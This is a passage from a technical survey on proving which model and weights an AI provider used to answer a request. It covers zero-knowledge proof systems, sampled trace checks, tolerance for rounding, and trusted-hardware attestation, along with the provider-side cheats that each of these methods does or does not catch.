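So far the verifier has supplied the random numbers, which would require a live exchange with every customer. The Fiat-Shamir method removes this requirement by having the provider hash everything it has sent so far and use the result as the next random number. Any change to an earlier message changes all the later numbers, so the provider can't prepare for them, but it can make many attempts. In Sable, each attempt has at most about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of success, so even a provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have no more than a one in several trillion chance of succeeding.

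The result is a file that anyone can check later. The verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the polynomial in each round, and compares the openings with the commitment in the registry. It accepts only if every check passes.

### The public inputs of a proof

A proof is useful to a customer only if it covers the customer's own request. Solberg's statement has five public inputs, and a provider could cheat if any of them were missing.

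| Public input | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|
| Weight commitment | Run a cheaper model and prove that model's computation |
| Prompt | Add hidden instructions, or reuse a proof from another request |
| Response | Prove one reply and send a different one |
| Decoding policy (temperature, length limit, stop tokens) | Make the output more or less random than agreed, or cut it short |
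| Client nonce | Try random seeds until the model gives the reply the provider wants |

The prompt has to be the exact sequence of tokens the model read. In Solberg's design, the customer splits the text into tokens and must receive any system prompt the provider puts in front of it. A proof that includes undisclosed text fails the check. The provider therefore can't keep its system prompt secret, as commercial providers usually do, unless it commits to that prompt separately, as in Song's design.

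Sable's policy requires the reply to end at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. Without this rule, a provider could save computation by ending replies early, because a valid reply would still be valid if cut short.

The nonce prevents the provider from manipulating randomness as described in the first section. Sable computes the random seed by hashing the nonce together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy, so the provider can't choose the seed. The provider can still refuse to answer until the customer sends a nonce that leads to a reply the provider likes. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt. With greedy decoding, the nonce has no effect, and a provider may harmlessly reuse a proof when a prompt is repeated.

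The Fiat-Shamir hash has to include the prompt and the commitment from the start. Otherwise, a provider could fix the random numbers and then search for a prompt or commitment that satisfies the equations.

### FlashProve

Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the LMArena episode, is the largest model for which anyone has published such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that produced them, on 2 November. Its developers work at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

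Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only roughly 17 billion of its about 400 billion weights, and the proving work depends mainly on the smaller number. The team used a public copy with 4-bit weights. Their program loads the weights from main memory in segments, so it needs just one GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB in the host machine. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to remain secure against quantum computers.

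Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.78 MB proof for each 1,024-token request. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one.

The speed of 110 tokens per second depends on processing many requests together. Razzaq reports 111 tokens per second with 24 requests in a batch but only 17 with a single request. A request of 1,024 tokens takes about 59 seconds on its own. In a batch of 24, its share of GPU time falls to just over nine seconds, but the customer waits nearly four minutes for the proof because the whole batch takes about 221 to 226 seconds.

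The figure also counts every token in the window, most of which may belong to the prompt. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, the greedy choice that follows the window. Covering a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, totaling about half an hour of GPU time and 3.8 GB of data. An optional setting lets one proof cover every token of a stored reply, but the test for each token is looser than requiring the greedy choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

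The 1,024-token limit excludes most documents and long conversations. Proving also took about 72 times as much GPU time across the runs as ordinary serving of the same model on eight H100s with the program vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, when serving was most efficient. A provider that proved just one request in a hundred would need 72 to 94% more GPU time than for serving alone.

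Some uses can tolerate the delay. For example, a proof that arrives four minutes late would still expose an intruder on the provider's servers, though it can't stop the false reply from reaching the customer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported the release under the label "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

*Maverick* (2026), not to be confused with Meta's model of the same name, has the customer's machine check the matrix calculations during generation, so the server doesn't have to do any work beyond inference. For a Llama 4 model whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer's machine needs 3.3 GB of stored data. This may suit a customer who is present throughout, but an auditor who arrives later would still need a proof like FlashProve's.

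### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve's security argument is long enough that mistakes could go unnoticed, so the team also wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that honest proofs pass (completeness), that proofs of false statements almost never pass (soundness), and that the proofs don't reveal the weights (zero knowledge).

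They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only the statements to which the soundness theorem applies. It runs slowly, so there is a faster C++ verifier for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, but a bug could still show up on an unusual input that the tests missed.

Pogorelec describes three versions of the system: the one in the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that all three match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the stated definitions, but a person has to read them and decide whether they describe the intended protocol. The team supplies an interactive viewer to help with this.

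The proving program has not been formally verified. This exposes the provider more than its customers, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement. The weights, however, stay hidden only if the prover adds its random masks correctly. A mistake there could leak information about the weights even if every proof passed.

### Sable and the systems before it

A single Sable proof covers a whole reply, including every generated token, the random sampling from the customer's nonce, and the stopping rule. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Solberg proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Proving four such runs in one proof took 253 seconds. A single run of 16,384 tokens, the same total, took 398 seconds because attention compares many more pairs of tokens in one long text than in four short ones. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8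 MiB, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

These times are 41 to 50 times what Solberg's own serving program needs for the same tokens. Compared with a faster server that uses ordinary 8-bit floating point, the factor for 4,096 tokens is about 90. But the benchmark uses a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens, and the ratio changes with reply length and the number of customers served at once. For a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply, Solberg's server needs about 20 seconds when it handles one customer and 2.4 seconds per customer when it handles 32 together. If proving time grows in proportion to length, the proof takes about 104 seconds, 5 times the serving time in the first case and 43 times in the second. Commercial providers combine requests whenever they can, so the higher figure is more realistic.

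Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they expose parts of the execution trace as well as the weights. A proof that covers several conversations also lets its verifier see all of them. The planned solution is recursion, in which the provider makes a second, much shorter proof that the Sable verifier would accept the first one. Solberg estimates that the first recursive layer would add about 10% to the proving work. The layers that would hide the weights do not exist yet, and so far only the part that proves the hash calculations has been built.

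FlashProve doesn't check the sampling and Sable doesn't keep the weights secret, so a company with secret weights and randomly sampled replies can't use either system to prove the full binding claim.

Progress since 2024 has nevertheless been fast. That year, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters.

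DeepProve falls between these systems and the current ones. It proves every generated token in a reply, whereas earlier work often covered only part of the calculation. Like Sable, it combines sumcheck with LogUp. The project's overview, *deep prove*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models, each covered from the token embeddings to the choice of the next token.

To compare systems of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses.

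| System and model | Tokens proved together | GPU | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

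Newer hardware accounts for some of the improvement since zkLLM. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100, and they run faster. The model in the last row is a mixture of experts that uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. Sable processes it only slightly faster than the larger Qwen2.5 model, partly because the work for attention and for the weight commitment doesn't shrink when fewer experts are used. FlashProve does much better on this type of model, but at a quarter of the context length.

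### The integer model and the model in service

The main technical objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a different model from the one providers normally serve. Floating-point serving doesn't give one exact result, so Solberg and the FlashProve team replace the original model with an integer model, which represents weights and intermediate values as whole numbers and uses tables to define functions such as softmax.

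The replacement changes the model's behaviour. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given the same preceding text, the two models had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. A common 8-bit floating-point version agreed with the original at 95.5% of positions and raised perplexity by 0.7%.

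The difference is much smaller on tests of ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the integer model scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores were 88.0% and 88.6%. Many of the disagreements are probably between tokens that are about equally good, but they still change the wording of replies. If the models disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, a 20-token greedy reply would be identical only about 5% of the time. Real replies would probably match somewhat more often, because models' predictions are more confident on their own text than on a Wikipedia article. Even so, a provider could not serve the 16-bit model and then prove the same reply with the integer one.

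The size of the gap depends on the model and the conversion. For the two Qwen3 models that Solberg tested, perplexity rose by 6.6% and 1.9%. FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. More precise arithmetic narrows the gap but slows the proof. Storing the attention queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that it would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

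The provider could answer this objection by serving the integer model, so that the proof covers exactly the computation that produced the response. Solberg's server generated 27.5 tokens per second for one customer, slightly more than an 8-bit floating-point server on the same GPU. With 32 customers, it generated 429 tokens per second, compared with 542 for the floating-point server, and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Customers would get a slightly weaker model at a moderately higher price, not counting the cost of proving. Evaluators would also have to test the integer model, because results for the 16-bit checkpoint would not fully apply to it.

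Serving Sable's integer model also introduces a new reason to refuse a request. The model has no defined output if certain intermediate values become too large, so an honest provider would have to stop. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences meant to provoke one. A customer could confirm such a failure by rerunning the prompt if the model's weights were open, but couldn't distinguish a real failure from an excuse if they were closed.

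The other approach keeps the floating-point server and proves something weaker about its output. In an optional setting, FlashProve uses the integer model to check tokens that server has already chosen, and accepts some that are not the integer model's top-ranked token. FlashProve-Next goes further and proves statements about the unmodified floating-point calculation, within a tolerance.

A weaker test makes some cheating harder to detect. A test that compares tokens with Sable's integer model has to accept disagreement at about 14% of positions, because honest 16-bit serving disagrees that often. The 8-bit version differs from the 16-bit original at only 4.5% of positions, so a provider that secretly switched to it would probably pass. A provider could also steer a reply by choosing the token it prefers wherever the test accepts several. A loose test may be enough for a customer who mainly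 fears being served a much smaller model. A regulator who wants to know that each reply came from one particular checkpoint needs either the provider to serve the integer model or a test with a tolerance small enough to exclude the substitutions that matter.

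## Committing to the served computation and checking random parts of it

FlashProve and Sable prove every operation behind a reply, which takes dozens of times as much computation as serving it. Another design takes less computation because the provider serves the reply as usual, commits to the execution trace, and then has to show only that a few randomly chosen pieces of it are correct. These checks would very probably catch a provider that ran a different model, since its trace would have errors almost everywhere, but they would probably miss a change to a single piece. The design's value therefore depends on how much of the computation a provider must alter to benefit from cheating.

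### Commit, challenge, open, check

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies the design to Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. It divides the computation into 163 chunks, about two for each of the model's 80 layers. The provider first commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Most designs hash such values into a Merkle tree and publish the 32-byte root, but this one uses polynomial commitments. Neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, so the provider can't claim one value as a chunk's output and a different value as the next chunk's input.

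In the challenge step, random numbers pick three chunks. The provider always adds the two chunks that touch the prompt and the reply, because otherwise a correct trace could come from another conversation. It then opens the commitments for these five chunks, and the verifier checks that each output follows from the input and the committed weights. Lim and Yong do this with the same sumcheck and lookup methods as a full proof. On a server with 2 TB of memory and no GPUs, the five chunks took 1,259 seconds to prove and 46 seconds to verify.

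The trace can also be much smaller. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server saves only the scores behind each decision, such as the choice of a token, and commits to them when it returns the reply. These scores take up about 1 KB per token for the largest open models.

As in a full proof, the provider has to commit before it knows the challenge. Otherwise, it could invent every piece that won't be checked. It also has to commit when it serves the reply. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes how a provider can cheat in SVIP, an earlier system in which the verifier asks for internal values afterwards. The provider can answer customers with a small model and run the advertised model only when a verifier asks.

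In Liu's scheme, the provider sends with each reply a commitment to each token's 32 most active features at one layer of the model. This added at most 2.1% to computation time in batches of 32, and all 17 substitutes Liu tested exceeded a threshold calibrated on honest runs. The provider could run the advertised model alongside a smaller substitute and commit to the advertised model's features, but that took 97% as long as honest service, so it would save almost nothing.

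Fiat-Shamir challenges are riskier here than in a full proof, because a provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects only correct pieces. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. If half of the computation is incorrect and the hash selects 20 pieces, a provider needs about a million attempts on average to avoid every incorrect piece. At that speed, this takes less than four hours.

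One remedy is to draw so many pieces that retrying is very unlikely to work. The other is for an auditor to release a fresh random value after recording the commitment. The auditor must accept only one commitment per request, because a provider that could register thousands and choose among them later would have the same advantage as before. The auditor also needs a rule for providers that stop responding after seeing an unfavourable challenge.

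### How many pieces to draw

Suppose a share s of the computation is bad. One random draw misses the bad part with probability 1 − s, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching the provider in one attempt is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Ten draws catch bad computation 99.9% of the time when half of the computation is bad, but less than 10% of the time when 1% is. The formula doesn't include the model's size, so a larger model needs no more draws than a small one.

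Lim and Yong check three randomly drawn chunks out of 161, which gives a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of catching a single bad chunk. If the provider corrupted one chunk in every reply, an auditor would need to check 37 replies for a 50% chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance. With 20 draws and eight bad chunks, the auditor would catch at least one bad chunk in a single reply about two times in three.

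Retries increase the number of draws needed. If a provider can make Q attempts, its chance of getting at least one clean selection is at most Q(1 − s)ᵏ. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, so (1 − s)ᵏ must be no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁴. At s = 0.5, each draw halves the provider's chance, so this takes 104 draws. Song reserves half of the permitted error for other failures, which raises the number to 105. At s = 0.1, each draw multiplies the chance by 0.9, and meeting the same target with the same reserve takes 691 draws.

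FlashProve-Next, Song's system, draws the pieces it checks from three separate pools: the computation on the input, the computation that generates the reply, and the choices of tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation makes up only about 5% of the computation. If there were a single pool, a provider could generate the whole reply with a model that needs less computation, and only about 5% of the pool would be bad. Within each of the two computation pools, a piece's chance of selection is proportional to the amount of computation in it, so s is a share of the computation.

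| Bad share the proof must exclude | Draws per pool | Draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws, and Song chose 50% as the default. The design therefore still accepts a reply as valid if just under half of the computation in a pool is bad, or if the provider replaced just under half of the tokens.

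Any bad piece that is drawn still makes the proof fail, so a provider with 49% of one pool bad would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to get a clean selection. With 10% bad, it would need only about 64,000, which is feasible if it can retry offline. Song also offers a mode that uses an outside random value and 51 draws per pool. If the provider has only one attempt, those draws catch a 10% bad share 99.5% of the time.

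### Allowing for rounding

Lim and Yong's proofs cover a fixed-point version of the model, which for TinyLlama picks the same top token as the floating-point original at about 85% of positions. Sable and FlashProve have the same difficulty with integer models. Song's proofs instead cover the floating-point values that the server computed. For each drawn piece, the prover starts from the inputs the server committed to, calculates a reference result, and shows that the server's output lies within a permitted error of it. Rounding errors don't build up from piece to piece, because each check starts again from committed values.

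A fixed percentage would not work as the permitted error. Imagine a processor that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and −1,000 in that order. It rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 and ends with 0, although the exact answer is 0.4. The error is 100% of the answer, yet the processor did every step correctly. Song therefore ties the permitted error to the size of the numbers that went into the sum. For a sum of products aᵢbᵢ, the condition is

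|computed − exact| ≤ γ · Σ|aᵢbᵢ| + η,

where γ depends on the number format and on how many additions follow one another, and η covers numbers too small for the format to store. Other operations have their own rules. The provider commits to its rules together with the weights, and a public limit keeps it from choosing very loose ones.

The permitted error stays small only if the prover checks each matrix multiplication separately. When Song checked whole layers of Qwen3-0.6B, the worst-case errors multiplied until the median permitted error was about 10⁸⁸ times the layer's own contribution, so the check would accept anything. Checking each multiplication separately requires the server to record about seven times as many values.

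Honest computations have to pass every time, partly to protect the model's hidden values. Whether a proof succeeds can depend on those values, so even rare failures would leak information about them. In Song's calibration on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks exceeded the permitted error. Later tests on five models, including two in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, also produced no false rejections across 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and expert routing and 1.96 million rows of other operations.

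These tests can't rule out a failure on other hardware or on a hostile prompt, and one common configuration did fail. By default, PyTorch lets the GPU keep some partial sums in 16 bits. On Qwen3-0.6B, this caused 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two kinds of matrix multiplication to exceed the permitted error, with errors up to 31 times the limit. An honest provider has to change that setting. Doing so and keeping the final token scores in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%.

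### Which cheats the checks flag

Song ran several cheats on Qwen3-0.6B, with six prompts and 48 generated tokens each, and measured how much of the computation they corrupted. The 8-bit weights were simulated.

| Cheat | Computation saved | Flagged, each piece alone | Flagged, with its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 21% | 82% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | Not stated | 68% | 100% |
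| 8-bit floating-point weights | Not stated | 68% | 100% |
| Low-rank approximation of the weights | 43% | 68% | 100% |
| Skipping every other layer | 38% | 23% | 97% |
| Skipping layers and recording zeros | 38% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Attention to the last 16 tokens only | 8–41% | 8% | 100% |

The most useful result is that every multiplication with 8-bit weights exceeded the permitted error, typically by a factor of 55 or more. Comparing tokens with an integer model, by contrast, would probably miss a switch from 16 to 8 bits.

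The zeros reveal a loophole, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. A provider could skip a layer, record zeros for its inputs and outputs, and pass nearly every check on individual pieces. Song closed this loophole by also checking the pieces that each piece depends on, up to three steps back, and counting the piece as bad if any of them is bad. The last column of the table shows the results of this method.

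Some shortcuts still go undetected because they change the result by less than rounding does. In a long conversation, most earlier tokens receive almost no attention, so the provider can leave them out. If it knew which ones to drop, it could save 12 to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52 to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more number for each attention head and token cuts these savings to 6 to 8% and 33 to 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to drop, so it would probably save less.

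A more worrying cheat is to replace the prompt's internal values with zeros from an early layer onwards and compute everything afterwards consistently. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, with only about 4% of the computation flagged. A provider that can retry offline would then need only about 70 attempts to pass. If the random value came from outside and the provider had a single attempt, 51 draws would catch the cheat seven times in eight. Song excludes this cheat from the guarantee as exotic and has not measured how it affects the replies, but a provider with enough money at stake could write the necessary code.

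The provider can also influence a reply where two tokens are nearly tied, as with other tests that allow a tolerance, though this saves no computation.

### What FlashProve-Next has done end to end

The only complete proof at the default strength is for Qwen3-0.6B. It covers 152 tokens, including a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning, and uses all 315 draws. Producing it on a consumer GPU took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The proof is 150 MB and takes 12 seconds to check.

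A redesigned prover took 570 seconds for the same model, about 103 times the generation time, and produced an 8 MiB proof that takes 11 seconds to check. But that run used 153 draws and a larger GPU, so the new software accounts for only part of the improvement.

Even with sampling, then, these proofs do not yet take less work than full ones. The ratio is no better than FlashProve's, even though Song compares against serving one request at a time, which is less efficient than serving many together. Much of the extra work comes from having to hide the weights and even which layers the draw selected. Song deals with this by proving only about 1% of replies.

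The revised prover also passed a 14-case test, in which the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected the other 13, including runs with altered weights, 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. Recording the values cut throughput by 53 to 85% in the original version and by 1 to 13% in a later version tested on Qwen3-4B.

There is less evidence for larger models. Song produced a complete proof for Qwen3-4B with only six draws, which shows that the software runs but gives little security. For a 30-billion-weight model, Song proved some matrix products with public weights but did not connect them to the served reply. The proof's internal size should at most double as the context grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but this is an estimate.

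The proofs also fall short of the design in places. The 315-draw proof checked dependencies only one step back, instead of the three steps used in the table of cheats. There is still no full argument that the redesigned prover's proofs hide the weights. Song's Lean proofs cover much of the reasoning about errors and draws, but they don't connect the abstract protocol to the code that builds the proofs.

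### Random paths through the network

If the weights need not stay secret, the provider can simply reveal the chosen pieces and let the verifier do the arithmetic. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this along a random path. The verifier starts from a published commitment to the weights, which could be the lineage's C. The provider commits to the value of every neuron, the network's smallest computing unit. The verifier picks a random neuron j in the output layer and receives its value aⱼ, the values aᵢ of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ between them. It then checks that

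aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where φ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of the feeding neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated neurons would work less well. Related models differ mainly in their later layers, so a neuron from an early layer would often pass.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine to prove the whole inference. Checking the new proof took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The new proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, and roughly half of it is weights and their openings. About 8,000 such proofs would contain as many bytes as the whole model, so a determined customer could eventually collect most of the weights.

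In their security argument, Anchuri and colleagues assume that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different traces, a property they call trace separation. Let ε₁ be the probability that this fails and ε₂ the probability that the path check misses a clear difference. They prove that a substitute passes with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. The theorem gives no values for ε₁ and ε₂, so experiments are needed to estimate them.

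Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 sequences. The average gap between the recorded values and the values the correct weights would give grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. This is good evidence that the check can distinguish models that differ by a whole course of fine-tuning. A quantized copy of the same model would be much closer to the original, and they leave quantized models to future work. That is a large omission for customers who worry that a provider will cut costs by serving a quantized copy.

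The theorem also assumes that the cheating provider commits to the substitute's real trace, but a provider could forge one instead. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces by numerical optimisation, and none of the about 3.5 million paths they tested came close to passing. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and security against arbitrary forgeries remains an open problem for language models.

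One random path catches a change to a single neuron in a layer of N neurons with probability at most 1/N. For example, a provider could run the real Llama 2 model and then change the reply by raising the score of one token. Llama 2 scores 32,000 possible tokens, so a random path would start at the altered score with probability 1/32,000, and an even chance of catching the change would take about 22,000 paths. Lim and Yong avoid this problem because their provider always proves the whole final step.

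### Checking the most sensitive layers

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the checks on layers where tampering should affect the output most. It estimates each layer's sensitivity from statistics of its weights. The provider commits to the internal values as polynomials in several variables, which are faster to construct than polynomials in one variable. After the commitment, the verifier selects layers, requests some of their values, and recomputes those values from the weights.

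For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, inference took 10.2 seconds. The provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the inference time), and the verifier's took 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The system detected 96% of the attacks in the main test. In a separate test of ways a provider might save money, it detected 90% of runs with 4-bit weights, 92% with low-rank weights and 99% with skipped layers.

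Those rates apply to the attacks that Baser and colleagues chose. Their general guarantee is a version of the detection formula. If the verifier selects a bad layer with probability p, and a share ρ of that layer's values is wrong by more than the tolerance, then k checks in the layer catch the provider with probability at least

p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ].

More checks within a layer can't raise this bound above p. A provider that knows which layers the verifier prefers can tamper with the others. When the verifier always chose the layers it considered most sensitive, such a provider escaped detection every time, although only 4% of attacks escaped and changed the output. When the verifier chose at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and about 11% escaped and changed the output. A verifier therefore has to decide whether it wants to detect any tampering or only tampering that changes the output.

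The verifier needs the model's weights but not a GPU to run them. The commitments depend on a one-time setup that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could open a commitment to false values. Several parties can run the setup together so that no single party learns the numbers.

### Proof and measurement in the three designs

| | FlashProve-Next | Random paths | TensorCommitments |
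|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights stay hidden? | Yes by design, but the argument for the faster prover is incomplete | No, each proof reveals some | No, the verifier has them |
| What follows from a theorem | A limit on the bad share, even for forged traces | A limit on missed substitutes, given trace separation and a good test | The chance of drawing a wrong value |
| What rests on measurement | How much of the computation a cheat makes bad | Trace separation and the quality of the test | How many values a cheat makes wrong |
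| Small deviations that pass | Changes below rounding, and small bad shares after enough retries | Changes to a few neurons, and perhaps quantization | Changes within the tolerance or in unselected layers |

All three depend on measurements at some point, because there is no theorem for how much of a trace a given shortcut will spoil. FlashProve-Next depends on them least, since its limit on the bad share of a trace holds even if the provider invents the trace. It is also the only one that suits a closed model, but it is currently far too slow for routine use on a large one.

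The two faster designs suit a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model, because the weights don't need to be kept secret and a customer without a GPU can still check the host's work.

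## How trusted hardware attests which weights a server loaded

The methods described so far let the provider's machine do anything and then check the result, which takes extra computation. Trusted hardware avoids most of that computation, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a machine, or part of one, whose memory the host's own software can't read or alter. Its chip can sign an attestation, a statement identifying the software loaded there. If the customer trusts the maker and can see from the source code that this software answers with one particular set of weights, the attestation is evidence for the binding claim. A well-configured server runs only a few percent slower with a TEE, whereas FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving.

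### From power-on to response

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Language models usually need GPUs too, so the provider pairs the virtual machine with a GPU that has a confidential mode, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. For a model with secret weights, the steps are as follows.

1. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host never has, and hashes the memory's initial contents. That hash is the launch measurement.
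2. The machine boots in stages, and the software in each stage hashes the next before starting it. This is measured boot.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode with verified firmware. It encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine and signs a report on its own state.
4. The server program generates a key pair in protected memory and requests a report from the processor. The processor signs the measurements together with a short field that the program can fill in.
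5. A key server checks this report. It traces the signature to the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the values published for the expected software. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key for the weights.
6. The server program decrypts the weights, hashes them, loads them onto the GPU and requests a second report that includes the hash.
7. A customer checks the second report, along with the GPU's, and encrypts a prompt to the program's public key.
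8. The program runs the model and returns an encrypted answer, which it may also sign.

The first report can't include the hash of the weights, because the machine can't decrypt them until it receives the key. An open-weight model needs no key, so one report is enough.

The measurements have to cover everything that could change how the server behaves. Cai and colleagues describe a Llama 3 8B endpoint whose launch measurement also covers the operating system's kernel, the small file system it starts from, and the kernel's start-up options. Those options include a hash of the disk, and a program in the small file system checks the disk against it. A provider that changes a file on the disk has to change the hash to pass this check, and changing the hash changes the measurement.

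Linux can also hash files as the machine opens them later. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains that the system keeps a log of these hashes and folds each one into a register that the operating system can't overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(file)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Software can add to the register but can't take anything out. If someone deletes a line from the log, the remaining lines no longer reproduce the register's value, which the processor signs.

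### How the weights get into the report

All these measurements concern software. Two servers with the same code and different weights produce the same measurements if the weights sit on a disk that nobody measures. The server program therefore has to hash the weights itself and put the result in the field that the processor signs. Let m be the measurements, pk the program's public key, h the hash of the weights, and n a fresh random number from the customer. The program computes

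d = H(pk ‖ h ‖ n),

and the processor signs m and d together. The customer receives pk and h, recomputes d, and checks the signature. Because n is new each time, the provider can't reuse an old report from a day when it ran the right model.

The processor signs m and whatever value the program supplied for d, without examining the weights. The customer can believe h only if the code with measurement m computes it correctly, so someone has to read that code. If the program hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file in between. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) prevents this for private inputs by hashing the copy in protected memory, and the program must hash the weights the same way. The paper's model digest also covers the adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, as well as the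 base model. A digest of the base model alone would miss an undeclared fine-tune. The code must also not load a second model later or forward requests to another machine.

Alternatively, the provider can put the expected weight hash among the measured start-up options and have the program refuse any other weights. The launch measurement then fixes the model before the machine starts, but every new version needs a new published measurement. If the hash is in the report field instead, the software measurement stays the same and only h changes.

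Duddu and He hash the weights once at start-up and reuse the digest for every answer. Hashing took 58 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 65 seconds for one with 9 billion. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion weights would take eight to ten minutes per start. This delay would matter only to a provider that restarts its servers often.

The customer then compares h with the digest in the registry. If the lineage ends at a file digest of the same weights, the two strings have to match. If it ends at a commitment C in another form, the customer of a closed model needs evidence that h and C come from the same weights. A TEE could also supply this evidence by running a short public program that takes the weights W and the commitment's random string ρ, computes both h and C, and has the processor sign the pair. Imamura calls this kind of statement a Confidential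 Computing Proof, in which an open program checks a relation between public and secret values and the attestation takes the place of a mathematical proof. The program could also apply a declared rounding step and report the digest of the rounded weights. Because the program would be ordinary code, running it would take about as long as computing the commitment and the hash. My one reservation is that the link from training to service would then be no stronger than the hardware.

 

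Attestation handles the rest of the binding claim more simply than a proof does. The serving computation F is whatever the measured code does on that hardware, in ordinary floating point, so nobody needs an integer model or a tolerance for rounding. The code can also draw the random numbers r inside the protected memory, where the provider can't choose them. However, attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. The compiler bug that made Claude occasionally miss the most probable token would have passed attestation, because the faulty program would have had the expected measurement.

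### Tying the answer to the attested machine

A genuine report can accompany answers from the wrong machine. Suppose a provider runs the real model on one attested machine, A, and a smaller model on a hundred ordinary ones. A customer connects to one of the ordinary machines, B, and sends a fresh random number. B forwards the number to A and returns A's report to the customer. The report's signature, measurements, weight digest and random number are all correct, but the smaller model on B answers the prompt.

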